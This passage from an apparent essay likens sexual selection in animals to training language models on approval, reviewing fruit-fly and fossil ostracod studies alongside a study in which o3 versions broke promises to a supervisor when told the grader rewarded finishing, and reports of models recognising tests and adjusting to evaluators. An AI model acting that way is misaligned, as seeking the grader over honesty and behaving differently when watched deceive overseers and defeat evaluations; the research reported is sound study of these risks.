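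This incident alone doesn't show that training on scores caused the behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested more directly whether models follow what they have learned about a grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

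The researchers did this with an early and a late version from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

More training made the model much more responsive to what the documents said about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on things like quotation marks, even when users or developers supposedly wanted something else. The results changed much less when the documents described conflicts between other authorities. These versions had received no safety training, so we can't infer from these figures how often the released o3 would break a promise.

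This difference between models and animals greatly changes the predictions, because a model that has learned to follow its grader can behave differently as soon as it receives new information about what the grader wants. Its good behaviour under one grader may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave under another, or when nobody is grading it.

### Does selection by choosers serve the population?

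If every female finds a mate, which males succeed may make no difference to the population. Sexual selection can still help the population if males with harmful mutations tend to lose, because the next generation then inherits fewer of those mutations. It can also harm the population if successful males harass females or put resources into display instead of caring for their young.

*Meta-analytic evidence that sexual selection improves population fitness* (Cally, Stuart-Fox and Holman, 2019) combined 459 results from 65 experimental studies. Researchers bred some populations with strong sexual selection on males and others with little or none, often by giving each female one randomly chosen mate, and compared traits such as lifespan and number of offspring.

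On average, sexual selection improved these traits by 0.24 standard deviations. If the traits follow bell curves, an animal from a population with more sexual selection would do better than one from a population with less about 57% of the time. For measures closely tied to a population's survival, such as the share of young that are viable, the improvement was only 0.13. Immunity worsened by 0.42.

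The benefit also depended on sex and environment. Stressful conditions included unsuitable food and higher temperatures. These estimates, in standard deviations, come from the statistical model that Cally and colleagues fitted:

| | Benign conditions | Stressful conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Males | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The benefit to males was not statistically significant. Small studies with favourable results were more common than expected, which suggests that some unfavourable ones went unpublished. Most of the experiments used invertebrates that are easy to keep in a laboratory. Removing sexual selection removes mate choice, fights between males and competition between their sperm all at once, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from females' choices.

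Fossils suggest that strong sexual selection can make a species more likely to go extinct. Martins, Puckett and colleagues (2018), in *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods*, studied 93 species of ostracod, a tiny crustacean with a hinged shell, from roughly the last 18 million years of the Cretaceous period. Male ostracods have longer shells than females of the same size because they need room for large sex organs, so the shells give a rough measure of how much a species invested in male reproduction. Species with the highest investment had an estimated extinction rate of 0.64 per million years, which corresponds to an expected duration of 1.6 million years. For species with the lowest investment, the rate was 0.06 and the expected duration was 15.5 million years.

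The researchers got similar results from rocks several hundred kilometres away. But there is no sign in living relatives that the longer shell is a display to females, and it probably reflects sperm competition. The fossils are therefore evidence about the danger of male investment, not of female taste. Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods*, later found a shift away from high male investment across the end-Cretaceous mass extinction, mostly through changes within surviving groups.

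We can't apply either result directly to language models. Fruit flies may benefit because sexual selection removes harmful mutations, which ratings don't do. But the experiments suggest that selection by choosers can help a whole population when the winners also have traits that benefit others. InstructGPT seems to have met this condition in part, since it invented fewer facts after training on raters' preferences. By contrast, a company that climbs a voting site's rankings by making its model's answers longer displaces a competitor, but its users may only get more to read.

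### What an origin in approval tells us

A trait that spread by pleasing choosers may be good or bad, depending on whether their approval matched the hidden quality while selection was going on. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss a model's courtesy just because developers trained the model to please, or to treat high ratings as proof of quality, as people sometimes do.

Suppose half the traits a model could acquire are good. In the following invented cases, we learn that choosers approved of a particular trait.

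| Choosers approve of good traits | Choosers approve of bad traits | Chance that an approved trait is good |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 40% | 80% | 33% |

In the first case, approval is not evidence about the trait either way, so we have to judge the trait by other means. In the second case it is evidence for the trait, and in the third it is evidence against it. A trait can also persist after the conditions that made it informative have changed. For example, employers had good reason to favour tailored cover letters before ChatGPT, and much less reason afterwards.

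The same reasoning applies when a model says it values honesty. A rater who likes the statement usually can't see whether the model behaves honestly elsewhere. Suppose models that behave honestly say this 99% of the time when asked, and those that don't behave honestly say it 95% of the time. If we started with a 50% estimate that a model behaves honestly, hearing the statement would raise that estimate to only 51%.

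The statement may still be true, because the developers may also have rewarded honest conduct. To find out, we need situations where an honest model would behave differently from one that only seeks approval.

In the promise experiment, for example, the late version of o3 kept its promise only 13% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task. If a reliably honest model would keep it 90% of the time, one kept promise there would raise the estimated probability that a model is reliably honest from 50% to about 87%. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise 91% of the time, so a kept promise would barely help distinguish it from a reliably honest model.

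Such tests are less useful if the model recognises them. Christiano said in a lecture that models can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Højmark and colleagues used training documents partly because a model might treat a grader's preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, treated the stated preference as a test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. Someone who saw only the finished code could have mistaken this for loyalty to the user.
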